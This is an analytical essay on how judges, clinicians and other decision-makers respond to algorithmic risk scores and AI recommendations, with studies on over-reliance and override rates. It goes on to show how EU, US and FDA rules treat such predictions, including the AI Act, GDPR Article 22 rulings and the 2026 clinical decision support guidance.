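*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but departed from the accompanying recommendations in systematic ways, so automation bias is not the main pattern in court. The study detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reports that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

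Frequent overrides are reassuring only if judges choose the right cases to override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance.

Randomised trials give a more favourable picture of judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believed to be the first randomised trial of risk scores with real judges. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also used data from a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool. It found that the tool's recommendations did not make judges' cash-bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the risk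 score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), the Public Safety Assessment's cash-bail recommendations are unnecessarily harsh.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the courts, tools and measures of success differ. A judge who has heard the details of a case may well know things that nine risk factors don't cover, but may still misjudge which details matter. All such comparisons rest on assumptions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

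People can also use their discretion unequally. Kentucky introduced its pretrial risk tool as a bail reform, but the tool increased racial disparities in release, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites studies in which decision-makers responded differently to an algorithm depending on the age or social position of the person concerned. So even a score that is equally accurate for two groups can lead to unequal treatment.

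A doctor's override isn't always better than the AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. Each time, they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided whether to change their own. When the two differed, the clinicians adopted the AI's answer 79% of the time, and 96% of those final diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, 32% were right. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Bad advice can explain at most 13 of those 46 new errors, because in the others the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct diagnosis.

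### Time, workload, blame and missing reasons

Time pressure can produce either failure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians about two minutes for each of 12 simulated emergencies. The AI's recommendations appeared only at the end of the spoken report. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had already answered and moved on by then. Earlier experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggest that hurried people stick with whatever came first, whether that was the machine's prediction or their own answer.

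Workload matters in a similar way. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's news item *Green* (2025) that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. People also defer more when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. But staff who get mostly false alarms, as at Stanford, have a reason to start ignoring them.

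The risk of blame gives people a reason to agree with an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine deciding a malpractice case in which a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the chemotherapy dose. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 American adults of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

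| Dose the doctor gave | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

With either dose, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher for the same treatment if the AI had agreed with it. The effect is modest, but it always favours agreeing with the AI. In Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts, physicians also considered a nonstandard dose more reasonable if the AI had advised it.

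People tend to trust an AI's advice less when it comes without reasons. Twelve of the trauma clinicians ignored the AI's recommendations, and several said the advice lacked nuance or that nobody had told them how the system was trained. One surgeon said that knowing how colleagues had trained made it possible to trust them. But some distrust is useful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found, in an experiment with 175 students, that such a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people took on.

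### A score or a recommendation?

A change in Kentucky law made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In early 2011, Kentucky used a checklist to sort defendants into low, moderate and high risk of missing court or being rearrested. A court officer could tell the judge the risk level over the phone, and the judge set bail within minutes. In June, a new law left the checklist unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

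Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as a comparison group. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

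The recommendation also added a policy choice to the prediction. It advised release without money bail for about 90% of defendants, although judges had previously released only 32% that way. To keep that rate, the state would have had to recommend release for checklist scores below 4 instead of below 14. Judges still kept a good deal of discretion. Even after a 50% rise from such a low base, they would require money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

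Since judges could already learn the risk levels, Albright thinks the recommendation worked mainly by reducing blame. Suppose requiring money bail has an expected downside of 3 units for the judge, and releasing someone who then reoffends brings 10 units of public criticism. The judge will release anyone whose risk is below 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the judge can avoid half of the criticism by pointing to a recommendation, 5 units remain, and the judge will release anyone whose risk is below 60%, even though the forecast is the same.

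*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised comparison in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some participants saw an AI model's output as a recommendation to call the police, while others saw the same output as a flag for risk of violence. The researchers deliberately biased one version of the model to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

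The table shows how much the AI's suggestion multiplied the odds that a participant would call the police. A value of 1 means no influence.

| | Biased model: recommendation | Biased model: flag | Unbiased model: recommendation | Unbiased model: flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Other participants | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

People who saw no AI output treated the groups alike. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for Black men than for white men, but the biased flags produced no clear difference. The flags gave people more room for judgment, which protected against the biased model but also reduced the influence of the unbiased one, so presenting output as flags can make a good model less useful.

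The trauma experiment illustrates that drawback. Compared with clinicians who had no AI, those who saw recommendations and risk predictions along with a summary of the patient's condition had 1.8 times the odds of making a correct decision. A summary alone produced no clear improvement. But comparing the two displays directly was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14).

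None of these experiments compared a percentage alone with a recommendation. Kentucky's judges heard one of three risk levels, the crisis-line participants saw a flag or no flag, and the trauma summary contained no risk estimate. A percentage may also put pressure on its reader. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who expects extra blame for a bad outcome after going against the score. The expected extra blame grows with the predicted risk.

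In the bail example, suppose a judge has good private reasons to estimate a defendant's risk at 20%. Release has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, less than the 3 units for money bail, so the judge releases the defendant. Suppose instead that the file contains a score of 60%, which would add 12 units of blame if the defendant reoffended. The expected loss from release rises to 0.2 × (10 + 12) = 4.4 units, so the judge requires money bail, even though he or she still estimates the risk at 20%.

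The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* likewise saw only a classification of patients, with no treatment advice, and most followed it. *Owning Decisions* adds that even descriptive output, which leaves the choice of action to a person, isn't neutral. Somebody has to decide what the software predicts and when a risk is high enough to flag.

The evidence therefore supports treating advice as more influential than prediction, though how much more depends on the wording and on who gets the blame. An agent would probably widen the gap. Kentucky judges had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the recommendation. With an agent, doing nothing counts as agreement, so time pressure and workload would almost always favour the machine's choice.

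### Advisers that explain themselves

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can give reasons for its advice and answer objections. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an answer deserves, although the studies it covers did not test this directly.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and ordinary online workers AI suggestions about tutoring decisions. When a wrong suggestion came without reasons, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. When it included written reasoning, the groups no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. A plausible argument may therefore reduce the advantage of expertise, though the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence for this.

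Doctors seem harder to persuade. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which an AI prediction improved diagnostic accuracy by 25.8% on its own and by 17.7% with a language model's explanation. The difference was not statistically significant. Trained clinicians largely resisted explanations that contradicted their own judgment, and the explanations brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

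People can also rely too little on a model's answers. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access could have gained a lot from the model, but either they didn't question it in a useful way or they didn't believe its answers.

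More recent tools make suggestions while the doctor is still thinking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested one during spoken consultations and reported a sign of over-reliance. An early suggestion leaves the doctor less chance to form an independent opinion to compare it with. Patients who consult a chatbot at home may have no independent opinion at all. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* proposes that AI should give these patients observations and open questions to take to the doctor, instead of a firm diagnosis.

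### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. People mostly can't do the checking the policies require. Requiring oversight also makes a faulty or controversial tool seem acceptable, because the agency can point to the official who makes the final decision. If the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. In Kentucky, a judge could also point to the recommendation, so it's possible that nobody would accept responsibility. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

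The best reply is that people often do better with a model than without one, and that they catch some of the model's mistakes. The trauma clinicians were right about 55% of the time without AI and about 64% to 68% of the time with its recommendations. But the researchers had made 75% of the recommendations correct, so a clinician who followed every one would have done better. Cases where a person and a model together beat both the person alone and the model alone are harder to find.

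Whether a person improves on a model depends on which outputs they override. Let a be the share of the model's outputs that are right, k the share of right outputs after which the person also decides correctly, and c the share of wrong outputs that the person corrects. Together they are right in ak + (1 − a)c of cases. That is better than the model alone if

c/(1 − k) > a/(1 − a).

To improve on a model that is right 80% of the time, a person must correct its wrong outputs at more than four times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, they must do so at more than 19 times the rate. In the breast-imaging experiment, the early-stage residents corrected 45% of the wrong outputs and spoiled 23% of the right ones. At those rates, they would improve a model only if it was right less than about two-thirds of the time. The advanced residents would improve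 one that was right up to about 90% of the time. These figures assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model, but the mammogram study suggests they might check it less.

The argument for removing the person therefore gets stronger as models improve. An article in the medical journal JAMA, co-written by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, argues that keeping humans involved may eventually make care worse, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. That could be true of average accuracy, but the formula counts all errors equally, and a person who corrects few errors may still catch the rare ones that would do the most damage.

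Agencies and hospitals seldom have the figures to tell whether their own staff catch an AI's mistakes. In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians agreed with the AI 91% of the time. That could mean either that the AI was right 91% of the time and the physicians caught every mistake, or that they approved nearly everything without looking. To find out, someone would have to slip known errors into the queue, as the radiology experiments did, and count how many the physicians stopped.

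## How does the law treat a score that someone else acts on?

A human reviewer who approves nearly everything gives little protection, but having one can still determine which legal rules apply. Suppose a credit agency's model estimates that a woman has a 12% chance of falling behind on a loan, and a bank refuses anyone above 10%. The agency only predicts, and the bank decides. Under the EU's AI Act, the model is high-risk whoever makes the decision. Under European data protection law, the rules depend on how heavily the bank relies on the estimate. Some American rules apply only if no person has a real say in the decision.

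### Classified by purpose

The AI Act classifies most systems by what their developers intend them for. *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, filters job applications, or helps police assess the risk that someone will reoffend. A system can be on this list without deciding or recommending anything. The credit agency's model is high-risk because it scores people, whereas a model that scores only companies isn't. Products such as medical devices come under the Act by a different route.

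High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, test accuracy, document how the systems work and make it possible for people to oversee them. Organisations that use the systems also have duties, such as monitoring them.

A developer can avoid most of these duties if the system fits one of the four exceptions on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

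| Exception | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level | Ranking the applications |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting departures from past decisions, with proper human review before anyone changes a finished assessment | Checking past benefit decisions for consistency | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
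| Preparing for an assessment | Looking up the law that applies to a benefit claim | Evaluating the claim |

All four exceptions exist because such systems typically don't "materially influence" a decision, meaning they don't affect its substance. A system needs to meet only one condition, and nobody has to assess separately how much risk remains. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

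Even a system that meets a condition for an exception is high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Almost any prediction about an individual counts. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that estimates whether a shipment breaks customs rules doesn't profile people, because it assesses goods.

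The exceptions therefore help clerical software much more than predictors. The Act relaxes its rules for systems with little influence, but a system doesn't qualify just because it only outputs a number. Evidence from Kentucky supports that choice, because judges there usually considered risk levels even before the law recommended how to act on them.

Developers judge their own systems first, which is a weakness. A developer that claims an exception must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept these requirements but simplified the registration.

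### Human reviewers, split systems and gaps in the list

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a developer can't take a hiring system out of the high-risk category by requiring a person to approve each result. The approval doesn't change what the system is for, and high-risk systems are already required to have human oversight. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. Replacing a recommendation with an evaluation doesn't change the category either, since the Commission considers that both play a decisive role.

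The guidelines also cover systems split into parts, like the debt collector's predictor and loop. If several AI systems, including AI agents that work together, jointly influence an individual decision in a high-risk use, the Commission treats them as one system. A part that would qualify for an exception by itself then loses it, unless it is genuinely separate and its output doesn't affect the assessment. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. This partly solves the problem of developers who can't see what their customers build.

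But these rules cover only the uses on the list. The debt collector's loop may not be on it, because the loop collects an existing debt and doesn't determine who gets credit. The AI Act could then impose heavier duties for a credit score that a loan officer reads than for software that sends threats by itself, although consumer law would still apply to the threats.

The credit category also has some odd limits. The Commission doesn't count holiday loans or premium credit cards as essential services, so the category excludes software that assesses people only for those. It also excludes fraud detection, even if a lender later uses the output to assess creditworthiness, and software that only sets the price of a loan, even if it uses a credit score. Yet in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a self-fulfilling forecast, the high interest rate itself made the applicant more likely to default.

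Classification by intended use also leaves out unintended effects. Annex III covers software meant to influence elections, but a newspaper normally publishes an AI's election forecast to inform its readers. The forecasting software is then not high-risk under that heading, even if the forecast keeps some voters at home. Forecasting bank runs isn't on the list either. The gap may not matter much for elections, because the measured effects on turnout are small. It could matter more for banks if many depositors relied on the same forecaster.

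The guidelines are a non-binding draft. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Duties that start in December 2027

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

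If a company puts a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. A credit agency could therefore introduce a model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting them. How long would depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

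### Predictions that European law bans

The AI Act has banned one kind of prediction since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that relies solely on profiling or on a person's traits and characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. The Act bases this ban on the presumption of innocence, according to the European Commission's *Recital 42* page. Under that principle, authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on a prediction based only on facts such as their nationality, debts or type of car.

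The word "solely" here refers to what the prediction is based on, so a police officer's careful review of a banned score doesn't make it legal. The ban doesn't apply if the officer's assessment already rests on objective facts linking the person to a crime and the software only supports that assessment. Police software of this kind is classed as high-risk instead.

Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, other information can also take a system outside the ban, but only if that information is "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines' examples of systems that are probably banned include one that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status, and another that rates children's risk of offending partly by the risk scores of their siblings and friends.

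Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban leaves out forecasts about places, as long as they don't profile individuals. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that predicts crime hotspots, even though extra patrols affect the people who live there.

The same article describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to score the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and risked discrimination. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it. The European Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec in a footnote to a sentence about the benefits of such systems.

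A credit score can also break a separate ban on "social scoring". The European Commission gives the example of a private credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to determine whether someone should get a housing loan. The ban can apply even if one organisation produces the score and another uses it. The score doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm, but it must play a sufficiently important role. The ban doesn't cover lawful credit scoring based on relevant financial data.

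### When producing a score is itself a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to credit scores. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

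A bank refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, about the data behind OQ's credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the law firm Michalsons, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

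The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

Under the ruling, an agency's scoring seems to fall outside Article 22 if the lender doesn't give the score significant weight, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. The same model's scoring can therefore count as decision-making when one bank uses it and only as supplying information when another does.

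The Court gave no figure for "strongly", and refusal rates alone can mislead. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with bad scores might have refused most of them anyway because of their low incomes. A better test would compare applicants who just pass the cut-off with those who just fail it, as the Stanford researchers did with their hospital alert. If the bank refuses 40% of those who just pass and 95% of those who just fail, the score adds about 55 percentage points to the refusal rate near the cut-off. But the agency needs the bank's records to know whether Article 22 applies to it.

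The Court returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the Court again treated the calculation of the score as an automated decision, even though the phone company might seem to be the one deciding.

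The Court also held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result. A formula alone isn't enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. If the agency claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must examine the material and balance both sides' interests.

Regulators have begun to enforce these rulings. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority banned the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant without their consent if companies would use the score for an automated decision. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Hamburg's authority applied the same principles to the financial sector that year. SCHUFA has also reformed its scoring, and PwC Legal says the changes address concerns that grew after the two rulings.

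Some of the law remains unsettled. The Court of Justice sent the SCHUFA case back to the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

### What counts as a human decision in America

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so state and city rules matter more. California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and loans, must comply by 1 January 2027.

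California's rules apply if a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets that test, the business must notify people in advance, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology.

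This test is stricter than accepting any human sign-off, but it doesn't require a business to show that its reviewers catch errors. The early-stage radiology residents misled by wrong AI estimates might well have passed a similar test, since they had the full report and were free to disagree.

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies if an employer relies on a score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

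A score can have more influence than its official weight suggests. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by adding 40% of an AI score to 60% of an interview rating, both out of 10. The law normally wouldn't apply, because the AI score has the smaller weight. But if interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8 while the AI scores range from 1 to 10, the AI score largely determines the ranking, because it can change a candidate's total by 3.6 points and the interview can change it by only 0.6.

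Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 paper and found audit reports from only 18. An outsider can't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply to them.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but its legislature postponed it before it took effect and continued to debate its scope. The original text covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including a prediction that someone uses as a basis for the decision and that can change the outcome. It imposes duties on developers as well as users. It would cover a credit score even if a loan officer made every final decision, so it is closer to the AI Act than to California's rules.

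American courts faced this problem earlier, in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

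Under the ruling, a judge must give reasons other than the COMPAS score that independently support the sentence. Reports with a score must also carry warnings, such as that the score is based on group data and that some studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

These limits apply to how courts use the score and require little of the program's maker. They are also hard to enforce, because a judge can usually find other reasons for the sentence in a criminal record, and nobody can observe what the sentence would have been without the score. Loomis never learned how COMPAS had weighed his answers, but the court considered it enough that he could check the information that went into the score. The Austrian customer had a stronger right to an explanation than Loomis did, although that case concerned a €10 phone contract.

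### One credit score under each set of rules

The table uses the earlier example of the applicant with a 12% predicted risk. In one version the bank's software refuses her automatically, and in the other a loan officer refuses her after giving the score only a little weight.

| Rules | Automatic refusal | Refusal by a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The model is high-risk | The model is high-risk |
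| GDPR, Article 22 | The agency has made an automated decision | The agency probably hasn't |
| US federal credit law | The bank must disclose the score and its reasons | The same |
| California's rules | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt |
| Colorado's original text | Covered, except for some banks | The same, if the score could change the outcome |

California's privacy law exempts most data that federal credit and financial privacy laws cover, so its rules matter more for hiring scores than for ordinary credit scores. New York City's law and the *Loomis* ruling don't cover loans.

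The duties also fall on different organisations. The AI Act places most of them on the model's developer, and they apply before anyone is refused a loan. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a credit agency's model can be high-risk even if another company uses the scores. A bank that receives only a number may therefore not count as a user of the AI system. The agency's staff, who never see the loan application, could then be responsible for human oversight.

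If a bank refuses an applicant partly because of a credit report, American federal law requires the bank to tell her which agency supplied the report and to disclose any credit score it used. The bank must also give her the main reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. These duties don't ensure that the scoring model is accurate, but the bank can't avoid them by having someone nominally review the decision.

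Under Article 22, adding a loan officer can change the agency's duties only if the officer's decisions depend less on the score. If the officer still refuses 40% of applicants who narrowly pass the cut-off and 95% of those who narrowly miss it, the bank relies on the score as heavily as if software made the same decisions.

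## When may medical software advise without being regulated as a device?

Under Article 22, a credit agency's duties depend on how heavily a lender relies on its score. In American law, the regulation of medical software also depends partly on how heavily doctors are meant to rely on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and a device may need the agency's clearance or approval before it goes on sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided it is meant to let them check the basis of its advice so that they don't rely primarily on it.

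### Four criteria for the exemption

Software must meet all four criteria. The examples in the table come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the law.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals: the software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Uses one laboratory result for blood glucose | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
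| Information: it works from ordinary medical information | Uses symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| Recommendations: it supports a professional's decision | Gives a doctor a ranked list of arthritis treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| Independent review: the professional can check the basis of the advice | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the full reports of the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full reports |

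For the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, roughly how it works and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out any data missing for the individual patient. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases offers only a list of follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider them. The FDA still considers the program a device because the developer discloses too little about the inputs, the test data and the factors behind each suggestion.

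The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or their carers. After a period for public comment, the US health secretary can also bring software back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. An agent that treated patients by itself couldn't qualify, because it would replace the professional's judgment.

The exemption fits the usual view that advice needs less oversight than action, but it was written for recommendations, and predictions fit it badly. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the previous version of the guidance, states that a risk score for a specific disease fails the recommendation criterion. The FDA considered such a score a specific diagnostic output, which directs a doctor instead of offering options. A ranked list of drugs could therefore be exempt while a risk percentage could not, which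 reverses the usual view that prediction needs less oversight than advice.

### What the FDA removed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and the four criteria in the law haven't changed. The main new policy is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

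Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such a recommendation as something non-device software may now provide, but under the FDA's guidance a specific output still fails the recommendation criterion. The difference matters because, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the FDA can withdraw its leniency without any change in the law.

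Lawyers also disagree about what happened to the passages on automation bias and urgent decisions. Comparing the two texts settles most of the dispute.

| 2022 guidance | Guidance of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| A single answer may make automation bias more likely than a list of options would | Removed |
| A risk score for a specific disease fails the recommendation criterion | Removed, and the FDA won't enforce the rules on some risk scores |
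| Software for time-critical decisions fails the recommendation criterion | Removed from the explanation, but still suggested by several examples |
| Software for time-critical decisions fails the independent-review criterion | Kept |
| Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act without a prompt, and urgency makes it worse | Kept, but moved to the independent-review criterion |

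JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA widened the uses of software that escape regulation by removing its discussion of automation and urgency. Covington, a law firm, says the FDA's approach to time-critical software hasn't changed. Covington is right about urgency. Software must meet every criterion to escape regulation, so a program for urgent decisions is still a device if it fails even one, and the new leniency doesn't apply to it.

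The correction of 29 January doesn't alter this. Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed that one reference to time-critical decisions remained under the recommendation criterion. According to its revision note, the FDA made a "minor correction", deleting such references from two pages to match the update of 6 January. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that urgency now counts only under the independent-review criterion. The editing is incomplete, since several examples in the corrected guidance still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", but the result for a developer is the same.

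JD Supra's reading is more accurate on automation bias. The FDA kept the definition but deleted its argument that users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, which was a main reason for preferring lists. The FDA doesn't explain in the new guidance why that argument was wrong. The experiments on clinicians' reliance don't settle the question either, because they didn't compare a single answer with a list.

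### Which risk predictions escape the rules

In the new guidance's examples of risk scores, the FDA won't enforce the device rules on software that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a common blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the rules apply.

Another example is software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA won't enforce its device rules if the estimate is based on the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence, and doctors review it while planning the transplant with the patient. It will enforce them on software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or in hospital and is meant to guide an immediate escalation of care. According to the March briefing slides, *Clinical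 Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), that version fails the independent-review criterion. A version that used medical images or genetic data without an accepted role would fail the criteria on signals and information.

Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear how far ahead a score must look to avoid device regulation. The official said in March that software predicting the next 24 hours is not always regulated as a device. The test is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. But the guidance also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, without specifying how far ahead it looks, so developers still have to guess which predictions qualify.

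Having time to check a forecast doesn't make the decision less serious. Suppose a transplant team turns down anyone with a predicted one-year risk of death above 30%. For one group of patients the true risk is 25%, but the software predicts 35%. The team refuses them all, although three-quarters would have survived the year. The doctors may have had weeks to read about the software's methods, but a general description wouldn't reveal the error for this group. As in the ECMO example, the hospital would have no later outcomes to reveal it either.

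### A deterioration score under the four criteria

A score used the way Stanford used the Epic Deterioration Index is a good test case for the guidance, though the guidance doesn't mention the index and the FDA might judge the actual product differently.

*Signals.* The score uses measurements from the patient's record. Vital signs that staff take at separate visits generally don't count as a pattern, but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do, even if the software gets them from the record. Whether the score meets this criterion seems to depend on how often staff or monitors take the readings. Recalculating the score every 15 minutes shouldn't matter by itself.

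*Information.* Laboratory results and separate vital signs are ordinary medical information. In the FDA's examples, readings that form a pattern fail this criterion too.

A score of 65 is a single, specific output, so it fails the recommendations criterion. The FDA could still choose not to enforce the device rules if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

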